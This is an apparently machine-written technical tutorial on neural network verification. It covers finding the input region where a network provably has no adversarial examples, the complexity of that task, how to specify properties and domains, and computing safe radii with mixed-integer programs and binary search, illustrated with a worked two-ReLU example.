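# Finding the input region where a neural network has no adversarial examples, and using it to judge and choose models

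## What verification usually asks, and the reverse question

Neural network verification uses automated mathematical proof to establish that a trained network meets a stated condition on every input in some set. Testing cannot establish this because the inputs usually form a continuum, so however many tests succeed, the network may still fail on an input between two tested ones. Most researchers choose the set of inputs first and then try to prove the condition on all of it. The reverse task is to fix the condition and look for the inputs on which it provably holds. This is much harder to solve exactly, and fewer people have worked on it.

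### Networks, properties and adversarial examples

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function. In most verification research that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early verification method for ReLU networks, calls a ReLU active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and the output is 0. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are active, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. This is much of the reason that properties of these networks can be proved, and also that the proofs are slow.

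A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, and for a trained network it is not obvious what that should be. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give the example of an animal classifier. Proving that it recognises dogs would require a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. People can write down narrower statements, for instance that small changes to one particular photograph do not change its label. Such a condition on the output is called a property. By convention, f(x) is a single number computed from the network's output at input x, defined so that the property holds when f(x) is above 0. For a classifier, f might be the score of the right label minus the score of a rival label.

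An adversarial example is an input at which the property fails, usually one close to an input the network handles correctly. Sensor noise can produce one, even though the name suggests an attacker.

### The forward question

Let S be the chosen set of inputs. Forward verification is then an optimization problem:

f* = minimum of f(x) over all x in S.

S is verified if f* is above 0, because if the worst input in S satisfies the property, every other input in S does too. If f* is 0 or below, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the problem this way, with S as the set of all points whose coordinates each differ from those of a given input by at most ε. In two dimensions, this S is a square with sides of length 2ε.

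A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x1, x2) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both inputs between −3 and 3. This larger square is the domain, the bounded set within which the search for failures takes place. Each ReLU switches on along a diagonal line through the origin. The two diagonals cut the domain into four wedges, and f is linear on each.

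| Wedge | Active ReLUs | f in the wedge | The property holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | both | 2 − 2·x1 | x1 < 1 |
| Top: x2 > x1 and x2 > −x1 | the one on x1 + x2 | 2 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 < 2 |
| Bottom: x2 < x1 and x2 < −x1 | the one on x1 − x2 | 2 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 < 2 |
| Left: x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | neither | 2 | always |

Suppose the given input is the origin, where f is 2, and ε is 0.5. In the right wedge, f is lowest where x1 is largest, so its minimum there is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. It never drops below 1 in the top and bottom wedges and stays at 2 in the left wedge, so f* is 1 and the query passes. With ε at 1.5, the same reasoning gives f* = 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1, so the query fails. The point (1.5, 0) is an adversarial example, which anyone can check by putting it into the formula.

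Two ReLUs gave four cases, and n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ. Each case is an easy linear problem, but Katz and colleagues report that splitting into all of them is practical only for very small networks. The networks they tested had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Modern verifiers therefore avoid most of the splitting. A complete verifier still settles every query if it has enough time. An incomplete one replaces each ReLU with straight-line upper and lower bounds, which is fast, but sometimes the bounds are too loose and it returns "unknown". Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that these bounds become looser as S grows. This is a practical reason to keep S small, even if the user wants to know about a larger region.

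### Why the set comes first

Fixing S is useful because it turns a vague worry about reliability into a yes-or-no question and specifies the threat. For example, a square of half-width ε around an image, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, describes an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε. A proof over that set is a guarantee only against this attacker.

In some applications, the engineering requirements define the set of inputs. Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 prototype networks that advise an aircraft whether to turn away from an intruder. One property they proved is that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. That distance condition defines a set of inputs without any need to examine the network.

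Fixed sets also make tools comparable. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define a competition instance as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that violates the property. Tools have become faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark, where the original verification times ran from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools each settled all 186 queries, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

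Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In verification, the question is whether a violation exists, and the evidence for a "yes" is the violating input.

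The proof relies on 3-SAT, the standard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short logical clauses. A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a construction of this type, a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for each logical variable. Half of the network evaluates the clauses and produces the first output. The other half pushes a second output above 0 whenever any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The 3-SAT problem has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 while the second stays at 0 or below. A method that could always find violations quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

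Users mostly want the opposite answer, a proof that no violation exists anywhere in S. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives the matching result that deciding whether S is free of violations is coNP-complete (coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence). Both results concern the worst case, and many practical queries are far easier. But hard queries also occur in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness. A leading complete verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries on them, and about one in twenty timed out.

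### What a fixed set leaves out

A "yes" does not show how much further safety extends. In the example, the query with ε = 0.5 passes, but we cannot infer from this that ε = 0.99 would also pass, or that the property holds throughout the left wedge, up to the edge of the domain at x1 = −3.

A "no" leaves out more, because the answer is the same whether the property fails on a small part of the square or all of it. The failed square with ε = 1.5 has area 9, and the property fails on only 1.75 of it, so it holds on about 81% of the square. With ε = 1.01 the answer is also "no", although the property holds on 99.5% of the square. If the centre is moved to (2, 0) and ε is set to 1, the answer is again "no", but the property fails at every point.

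*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) raises the same complaint about comparing networks. If two networks each violate a property somewhere, a yes-or-no verifier cannot rank them. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) adds that one network may have a small patch of violations around the counterexample while the other has many large ones. That difference would surely matter to a user choosing between them.

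In the competition report, contributors explain how they chose S. For traffic-sign recognition, they took ε from the list 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. For a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components, they varied the perturbation between 5% and 40%. For one group of image classifiers, they set ε to 1/255, then discarded every image on which an attack succeeded and every image that a simple verifier could handle. For a power-grid benchmark, they adjusted the perturbation size and the violation they would tolerate, depending on whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample.

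This is a sensible way to test verifiers, since a query that is trivial or hopeless for every tool is of little use. But it is a poor guide for someone who has to decide which inputs a particular network can handle. That person can try several values of ε and see where the answer changes, but must still assume a shape for the set and a point to centre it on. The forward question is the right one, however, when the application determines the set, as with the distant intruder. It is also right for the competition's benchmark on safety certificates for control systems, where the property must hold over the whole bounded state space.

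### The reverse question

The reverse problem keeps the property and makes the set the unknown. Write D for the domain. The safe region is

C = all x in D with f(x) > 0.

C is a preimage, the set of inputs that a function maps into a given set of outputs, here the positive numbers. Chehade and colleagues call it the verifiable input space. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it the restricted preimage, since it is limited to a bounded domain. Their method, *PREMAP*, covers the region with flat-sided pieces. Marzari and colleagues call the task of finding C AllDNN-Verification.

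For the example network, simplifying the conditions in the table of wedges gives the answer. When |x2| is at most 1, the property holds exactly when x1 < 1. Any point with x1 below 1 satisfies the condition of its wedge, while a point with x1 of 1 or more lies in the right wedge and fails that wedge's condition. When |x2| is above 1, the conditions for the top and bottom wedges combine into x1 + |x2| < 2. Every point in the left wedge satisfies this inequality, and the property fails in this part of the right wedge because x1 exceeds 1 there.

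The region is therefore a hexagon with corners at (−3, −3), (−1, −3), (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (−3, 3), minus the three edges on the right, where f is 0. The middle strip is 4 wide and 2 high, so its area is 8. The part above it narrows steadily from 4 to 2 over a height of 2, so its area is 6, and the part below is its mirror image. The total area is 20, out of 36 for the whole domain.

The hexagon is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two safe points is also safe. This is by design, since both ReLUs enter f with a minus sign, which forces f to bend only downwards. Chehade and colleagues warn that in real networks the region is often non-convex, may consist of separate pieces and has many dimensions.

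Checking whether one input belongs to such a set takes a single run of the network, but describing the whole set is hard. To measure the region, plan around it, or make a claim about infinitely many inputs, one needs a finite description, such as a list of inequalities, and for a large network that list can be enormous. Zhang and colleagues note that the exact method has to divide the domain into all the pieces on which the network is linear, as the table does, and that the number of activation patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

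The reverse problem belongs to a harder complexity class. NP concerns whether a solution exists, while #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting also answers the yes-or-no question, because a solution exists whenever the count is not zero. In their paper on counting, Marzari and colleagues treat the inputs as a very fine but finite grid and show that the construction behind the NP-completeness proof pairs each solution of the logical puzzle with exactly one violating input. Counting violations is therefore as hard as counting solutions to 3-SAT, which is #P-complete.

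Finding the region itself is at least as hard as counting the safe inputs, because anyone who could list them all could also count them. In their paper on enumeration, Marzari and colleagues also show that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an estimate of the region's size to within a constant factor, unless P equals NP, which few researchers expect.

How bad this is in practice depends heavily on the number of inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that for networks with a single hidden layer, forward verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed. The time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The number of inputs matters because each neuron makes one flat cut through the input space, and in few dimensions the cuts can't produce very many pieces. With 300 neurons and 5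 inputs, there are at most about 20 billion pieces, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. With 300 or more inputs, there can be 2³⁰⁰ pieces.

Better algorithms probably cannot remove this dependence. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that going through the linear pieces one by one is essentially optimal in the worst case, given a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is. Their result is for the forward question, but it also matters for the reverse one because a full description of the region would answer any forward query about sets inside the domain. An exact description is therefore realistic for a small controller with a handful of sensor readings, but in general infeasible for an image classifier with thousands of pixels.

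### Approximating from inside and from outside

The remaining option is to approximate the safe region, and the guarantee depends on the type of approximation. An under-approximation lies wholly inside the safe region, so the property holds at every point in it. An over-approximation contains the whole safe region and may also contain unsafe inputs, so it guarantees only that the property fails at every point outside it.

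In the example, the hexagon contains the rectangle of all points with −3 ≤ x1 < −1 and the rectangle with −1 ≤ x1 < 1 and |x2| ≤ 1. Together they form a simple under-approximation with area 16, which covers four fifths of the safe region and misses two triangles of area 2 each. The condition x1 < 1, applied to the whole domain, gives an over-approximation of area 24. Treating it as a safe region would be wrong on a sixth of its area, including at the point (0.9, 2.5), where f is −1.4.

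Chehade and colleagues criticise an earlier method because it encloses the safe region from outside, so some of the points it returns may be unsafe. Over-approximations like this have other uses, such as showing that an input is unsafe, but only a set proved to lie inside the safe region should be called a verified region.

However, the empty set is a valid but useless under-approximation of every safe region. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, therefore define the approximate problem so that the pieces must lie inside the region and together fill at least a stated share of its volume. The volume requirement brings back the difficulty of counting, because computing the share requires knowing the volume of the whole region, which researchers in practice estimate by random sampling.

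### Why anyone might want the region

Chehade and colleagues name three plausible uses for a verifiable input space: choosing between models, judging robustness and designing reliable controllers. If two networks both fail somewhere, the sizes of their safe regions might show which one fails less. For judging robustness, Marzari and colleagues argue that a map of the failures is more informative than a single counterexample, because engineers can use it to debug the network, collect better training data or avoid risky inputs. For control, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, observe that one should run a controller only from states where its safety constraints will continue to hold. This is a stronger requirement than a property of one output, because each action changes the next input.

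These claims still need evidence, and there are two reasons to doubt them. Volume counts every input in the domain equally, but the inputs a network receives in use may cluster in a small part of it. Someone also has to choose the domain, which brings back some of the guesswork that the reverse question was supposed to remove. In the example, 56% of the square from −3 to 3 is safe, but if the domain is the square from −1 to 1, the same network is safe everywhere except on one edge.

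## Writing down the property and the domain

Every method for finding a safe region takes the function f and the domain D as given. A mistake in either carries through to every later guarantee, because a proof covers only the formula as written, even if the writer meant something else.

### Classifiers: one margin for each rival

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the right class for the starting input is k. For each rival class l, define the margin

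m_l(x) = score of k − score of l.

The network answers k only if all these margins are above 0, so f has to be the smallest of them:

f(x) = minimum of m_l(x) over all l other than k.

The safe region is then the intersection of the regions for each rival. Taking the minimum of the margins adds little difficulty, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so a few extra neurons can combine them into one number. One can also search against each rival separately and keep the smallest radius.

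Proving that a region is safe against one rival does not prove that it is safe against the others. In the example network, f is the margin over one rival, and we add a second rival whose margin is x1 + 2. The square centred on (−1, 0) with half-width 1.5 is safe against the first rival, except at two corners where f is 0. But it contains the point (−2.4, 0), where the margin over the first rival is 2, its maximum, and the margin over the second is −0.4, so the network gives the wrong answer. Adding the second rival removes all points with x1 at or below −2 and reduces the safe region's area from 20 to 14.

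Chehade and colleagues state their image property for a single rival class in the main text and take the minimum over all rivals only in the appendix, so a reader can easily get the property wrong. For MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, that minimum is over nine margins.

Sometimes the user wants a guarantee against only one wrong label. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) call this targeted robustness in *DeepSafe* and give the example of a car that reads traffic lights. The car must never mistake a green light for a red one, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. On MNIST and the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, they found some regions that were safe against every wrong label and others that were safe only against particular ones.

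### Regression: physical limits

A regression network outputs quantities, so its property often comes from physical limits. The main example in Chehade and colleagues' paper is a network that imitates a solver for optimal power flow, the problem of choosing how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. The grid is the IEEE 9-bus system, a small standard test case. The network takes three demands and returns three generator outputs g1, g2 and g3, all in megawatts (MW). The generators can run between 30 and 100, 60 and 200, and 30 and 100 MW, which gives six margins:

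f = min(g1 − 30, 100 − g1, g2 − 60, 200 − g2, g3 − 30, 100 − g3).

The main text is again looser than the appendix because it mentions only the upper limits. If those were the only limits, a network that assigned a generator an output of −50 MW would pass.

To make training data, Chehade and colleagues started from nominal demands of 125, 90 and 100 MW, varied them with 10% uniform noise and solved 1,000 cases. They then found that the nearest demands at which the trained network breaks a limit are 16.24 MW away, measured by the largest change in any one demand. The verified region is therefore a cube with that half-width. If the noise was up to 10% either way, the cube extends beyond the training data in every coordinate:

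| Nominal demand (MW) | Training range (MW) | Verified range (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 112.5 to 137.5 | 108.76 to 141.24 |
| 90 | 81 to 99 | 73.76 to 106.24 |
| 100 | 90 to 110 | 83.76 to 116.24 |

The training range fills only about 26% of the cube's volume. This does not weaken the proof that all six limits hold throughout the cube, because the proof depends on the network's weights, not its training data. But the proof does not cover the quality of the outputs. At the corner with the highest demands, total demand is 363.72 MW, and nothing guarantees that the three generators together supply that much or do so cheaply.

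A network that ignores its input and always returns 90, 130 and 95 MW respects all six limits everywhere, so its safe region is the whole domain, however large that is. Its outputs add up to 315 MW, which is right for the nominal demands but 48.72 MW short at that corner. Ranking networks by the size of their safe regions would put this useless network first.

Part of the gap is easy to close by requiring total output to stay within a set tolerance of total demand. This adds just two margins, both linear in the network's inputs and outputs. Cost is harder to cover because the property would have to refer to the cheapest plan, which changes with demand. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) outlines a general form for such properties, in which the prediction provably stays within a fixed distance of the true value. The solver then needs a description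 of both the true value and the network.

### Which inputs can occur

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tested networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. They scaled every input to lie between 0 and 1, so the domain is a box. This box can contain states that no grid could be in. In their 9-bus case, which includes a wind farm, one generator has to absorb any difference between supply and demand, but the box doesn't account for that generator's limits.

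The effect showed up when they searched for the highest wind output that each of two networks would still classify as safe. The solver set the load and all other generation to zero and raised wind to 97.4% of capacity for one network and 99.1% for the other. The true maximum is 92.5%. Adding the generator's limits to the domain lowered the results to 90.3% and 89.0%. On a larger grid with 162 buses, they measured how far all inputs could move from zero generation before a network stopped classifying the state as unsafe. Excluding impossible states raised this limit from 59.4% to 65.2% of the input range, close to the true figure of 66.2%. Excluding inputs from the domain can only remove violations, so the safe radius stays the same or grows.

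They could make these comparisons because a conventional solver can compute whether a given state is really safe. The comparisons also showed that one of the 9-bus networks had a slightly larger "safe" region than the grid itself around the state with no load or generation. In the excess part, the network provably classifies states as "safe" when they are not.

### When the true label changes

Image classifiers have the same problem, but no solver can compute the true label. If the starting picture shows a 3, the property "the answer stays 3" is appropriate only while the altered picture still shows a 3. Pictures far enough from the original show a 5 or an 8. A network that still labels them 3 is wrong even though f is above 0, so a larger region beyond that point means a worse network.

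Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. The network gives the same answer as for the original input, but a person would give a different one. No verifier will report them, because the property as written holds. Jacobsen and colleagues defined these examples through preimages, so they are a particular danger for anyone trying to find a large preimage.

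Their main experiment used a network that can also run backwards, from its final layer to an image. Some of the numbers in that layer are the class scores, and the rest don't affect which class the network picks. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same scores as the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the network's 29.5% error rate was close to that of standard networks of the time. A conventional network failed in much the same way when they searched for such images step by step.

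They also added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on the training digits but had a 73.8% error rate on test digits without the pixel, because it had learned to ignore the digit itself. A modified training objective reduced the error of their reversible network from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still poor.

These experiments set no limit on how far an image could move. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked whether the true label can change inside a radius that researchers had already certified. For each of 100 MNIST test images, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test image within a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers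 also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

The tested network came with a proof that at least 87% of the original test images keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatically generated images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the labellers' only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched theirs 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of these images.

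Training for robustness made this worse. Of the images that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label on 33%, and a network trained to resist changes of that size gave it on none. The sets were small, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that clean, centred digits allow shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 in MNIST fairly well, and still does after changes of 0.4.

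No choice of radius can fully solve the problem. Suppose the smallest change that turns a picture into another digit has size ε*, and some harmless changes are larger than ε*. Any radius large enough to include those harmless changes also includes the label-changing one. A different distance measure could avoid this only if it always placed pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

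Later work has mostly confirmed the problem without removing it. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes a training method that changes the target answer when a perturbation is large enough to change what people see. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a trade-off when a network trains on both kinds of adversarial example. The problem also occurs outside images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) found it in every graph network tested, for many nodes in synthetic graphs. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes straight paths between photographs that look completely different to people, and a network's confidence barely changes along these paths.

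Average certified accuracy can hide an imbalance between classes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026) tested a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling, with guarantees obtained by a standard method that adds random noise to the input. At high noise levels, certified accuracy was still about 45%, but nearly all of it came from faces that were not smiling. A domain built around realistic variations of the image gave more balanced guarantees. Reporting results separately for each class would reveal such an imbalance.

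### How far small radii and bounded domains help

One reply is that verifiers rarely work at distances where labels change. The nearest adversarial example that Chehade and colleagues found for an MNIST "7" was 0.1 away and looked almost identical to the original. Even at 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues' program changed people's answers on only 21% of images. The objection is therefore weak for a single ball around a digit at the radii verifiers usually reach.

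The problem is more serious when a method joins many balls together, because a chain of small balls can lead far from the starting picture, and the property requires the original answer all the way along. The pixel limits do not stop the chain where a 7 becomes a 1, so the domain needs an outer boundary based on the label.

What counts as a small change also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, researchers commonly allow each pixel to change by 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 images that fooled their best network after changes within this limit. Based on the answers of three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of those 727, most of the people gave the same new label as the network.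 It was a mistake to require the original label for these images, and the network was arguably right to change its answer. This study was small. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger one on photographs, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used a robust network to design changes that researchers had presumed too small to affect people, and about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had little effect.

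Physical limits do not change with the input. A generator rated at 100 MW has that rating at every level of demand, so moving away from the nominal demands cannot make the property false the way changing a picture can. The region may become irrelevant if its demands never occur, but the guarantee remains true.

Labelled data can also supply the boundary. Gopinath and colleagues group the known inputs into clusters and keep splitting them until every cluster has a single label. They then verify the network within the clusters, assuming that unlabelled inputs nearby share that label. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail towards the edge of a cluster, where there are few examples.

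### Choices to record

A radius means little without the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. If all 784 pixels in an MNIST image change by 0.1, the size of the change is 0.1 by the largest single difference, 2.8 by Euclidean distance and 78.4 by the sum of the differences.

Units matter for the same reason. The 16.24 MW radius is 13% of the first nominal demand but 18% of the second. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis scale each input by its own range, so in their 9-bus case a 10% change is 20 MW of load but 30 MW of wind. A cube in one set of units is generally a stretched box in another, so the largest cube may touch a different violation when the units change.

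The record should include the bounds on each input and any constraint that links inputs, such as the balance of supply and demand. It should also list all the rival classes or output limits that f covers.

Ties also need a rule. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis treat equal scores as "unsafe", because wrongly calling a grid safe is the more dangerous error. The condition f > 0 likewise counts a tie as a failure. For generators, this is stricter than the engineering rule, which allows an output of exactly 100 MW. The cheapest plan often runs a generator at its limit, where f is 0 even if the network's answer is perfect. An engineer may want to allow a small tolerance there, and its size should be part of the stated property.

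## Finding the largest safe ball around one input

With a property, a domain and a norm in place, the simplest region to look for is a ball around an input that the network handles correctly. Its size is the safe radius, the distance from the centre c to the nearest input in the domain at which the property fails:

r = minimum of ‖x − c‖ over all x in D with f(x) ≤ 0.

Every input in D at a distance less than r from c satisfies the property, and any larger ball around c contains a failure. In the maximum norm, where distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, the ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. For the example network with c at the origin, r is 1 in this norm because the nearest failures lie on the hexagon's vertical edge at x1 = 1.

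One can solve this formula directly as an optimization problem, or try different radii and put each one to a forward verifier.

### Solving for the nearest adversarial example

Chehade and colleagues solve the formula directly. The condition f(x) ≤ 0 makes this difficult because every ReLU puts a bend in f. They handle the bends with a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimization problem in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers.

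Take one neuron with input z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose z always lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. A variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is on. Four linear constraints then describe the neuron exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, and y ≥ 0 rules out a negative z. If a is 0, the third constraint forces y = 0, and y ≥ z then rules out a positive z. The last constraint then has no effect, because z is always at least l. This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constants (here u and −l) that cancel a constraint when it doesn't apply.

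The maximum norm needs only one more variable, t, which the program minimizes subject to t ≥ |x_i − c_i| for every coordinate i. In the example network, with c at the origin, the two binary variables have four possible settings. With both ReLUs on, f ≤ 0 becomes 2·x1 ≥ 2, so t is at least 1. With only one on, it becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 2 or x1 − x2 ≥ 2, and t is also at least 1. With both off, it becomes 2 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The minimum over the four settings is t = 1.

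A solver avoids trying every setting. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear problem whose answer can't exceed the true one, and then fixes the binary variables a few at a time. The easy problem is only useful if l and u are close to the values z can really take. With a fractional a, the best the constraints can guarantee is

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line from 0 at z = l up to u at z = u. Over the whole domain of the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −6 to 6. At the origin the line then allows each ReLU an output of 3, so f could be as low as −4 at a point where it is really 2. Suppose the solver already has an adversarial example at distance 1. It can ignore everything further away, the two sums range only from −2 to 2, and f at the origin can be no lower than 0.

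If tight bounds show that z never changes sign, the neuron needs no binary variable. For instance, within distance 1 of the point (−2, 0), both sums stay at or below 0, so both ReLUs stay off. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on this effect. It rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can switch while the function it computes stays the same. This makes the same property harder to prove.

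### Searching over radii

The second route works with any forward verifier, because a property that holds throughout a ball also holds throughout every smaller ball with the same centre. The search keeps a lower end L, which starts at 0, and an upper end U, which starts at the distance of a known adversarial example. An attack, a program that looks for failures by following the network's gradient, usually supplies that example. The verifier then checks the ball whose radius is halfway between L and U. If it proves the property, L rises to that radius, and if it finds a counterexample, U drops to the counterexample's distance, which may be well inside the ball. Each settled query at least halves the gap between L and U, so seven of them shrink a gap of 1.5 to below 0.012.

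On the example network, an attack might return (1.5, 0). A complete verifier then proves the property at radius 0.75. At radius 1.125, it finds a counterexample, such as (1.1, 0.3), where f is −0.2, so the safe radius is between 0.75 and 1.1.

An adversarial example gives an upper bound, U, on the safe radius, but a lower bound requires a proof. Neither bound changes when an attack finds nothing, or when a verifier times out or returns "unknown". A MIP solver that stops early can still provide both, with the upper bound coming from its best adversarial example and the lower from its best proven bound. Unless the two bounds are equal, the result is an interval, and reporting U alone as "the safe radius" could overstate how far the network is safe.

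An "unknown" result often reflects the limits of the verifier more than those of the network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) ran two incomplete verifiers on an MNIST network at one fixed perturbation size. A fast one based on linear bounds proved 14% of the images safe, and a slower one based on optimization over matrices proved 22%. Running the slow verifier only where the fast one had failed proved 36% safe and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the two verifiers apparently proved almost none of the same images safe. The true share of safe images could have been as high as 48%.

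### Exact distances, 2017 to 2019

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini and colleagues ran this binary search with Reluplex, an early verifier by Katz and colleagues. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest input with each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network and norm.

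In the maximum norm, 38 of the 90 searches finished. For those inputs, the attack found adversarial examples 0.042 away on average, while the nearest ones were 0.038 away. The attack was close but not exact because following the gradient can end at a local minimum. Taking a small step from the original image towards the true nearest example was enough to lead the attack towards that example, but random steps hardly helped.

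They repeated the experiment on a network trained on its own adversarial examples. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average exact distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 on the original network to 0.165 on the retrained one. An exact distance is stronger evidence than a failed attack because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer on the retrained network than on the original.

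The finished searches overrepresent the less robust cases, because the verifier tended to run out of time on the more robust ones. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on the finished searches but 0.063 over all 90. For the unfinished searches, Carlini and colleagues recorded the smallest adversarial distance found before time ran out, which is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made the direct route practical by tightening the neuron bounds l and u before the main search. They found nearest adversarial examples 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods, and resolved fixed-radius queries on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. On one MNIST classifier, with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that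 the rest had none within that limit.

GeoCert, a method by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), instead grows the ball outwards through the pieces on which the network is linear. It starts in the piece that contains the input and lists the distance from the input to each of that piece's faces. It then repeatedly takes the nearest face off the list. If the face borders another linear piece, GeoCert adds that piece's faces to the list. If the face is one where f reaches 0, the search ends, and the distance to that face is the exact radius of the largest safe ball.

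In the example, the point (−1, 0) lies in the left wedge, 0.5 away from each diagonal. Crossing the diagonals leads into the top and bottom wedges. The next faces, where these wedges meet the right one, are 1 away, and the lines where f is 0 in the top and bottom wedges are 1.5 away. The proven radius therefore grows from 0.5 to 1 and then to 1.5, and stopping early still gives a valid lower bound. However, the number of pieces becomes enormous when there are many inputs.

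### Cheap lower bounds

Most verifiers start with a shortcut that takes much less computation than an exact method. We can see how much precision each shortcut loses by applying it to the example network on the square of half-width ε around the origin.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each ReLU outputs at most 2ε and f is at least 2 − 4ε. This lower bound is positive for ε below 0.5. It is pessimistic because no input makes both expressions equal 2ε, since the first requires x2 = ε and the second requires x2 = −ε.

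A linear relaxation keeps track of how the quantities depend on the input. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the line above a ReLU is z/2 + ε. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

(x1 + x2)/2 + ε + (x1 − x2)/2 + ε = x1 + 2ε.

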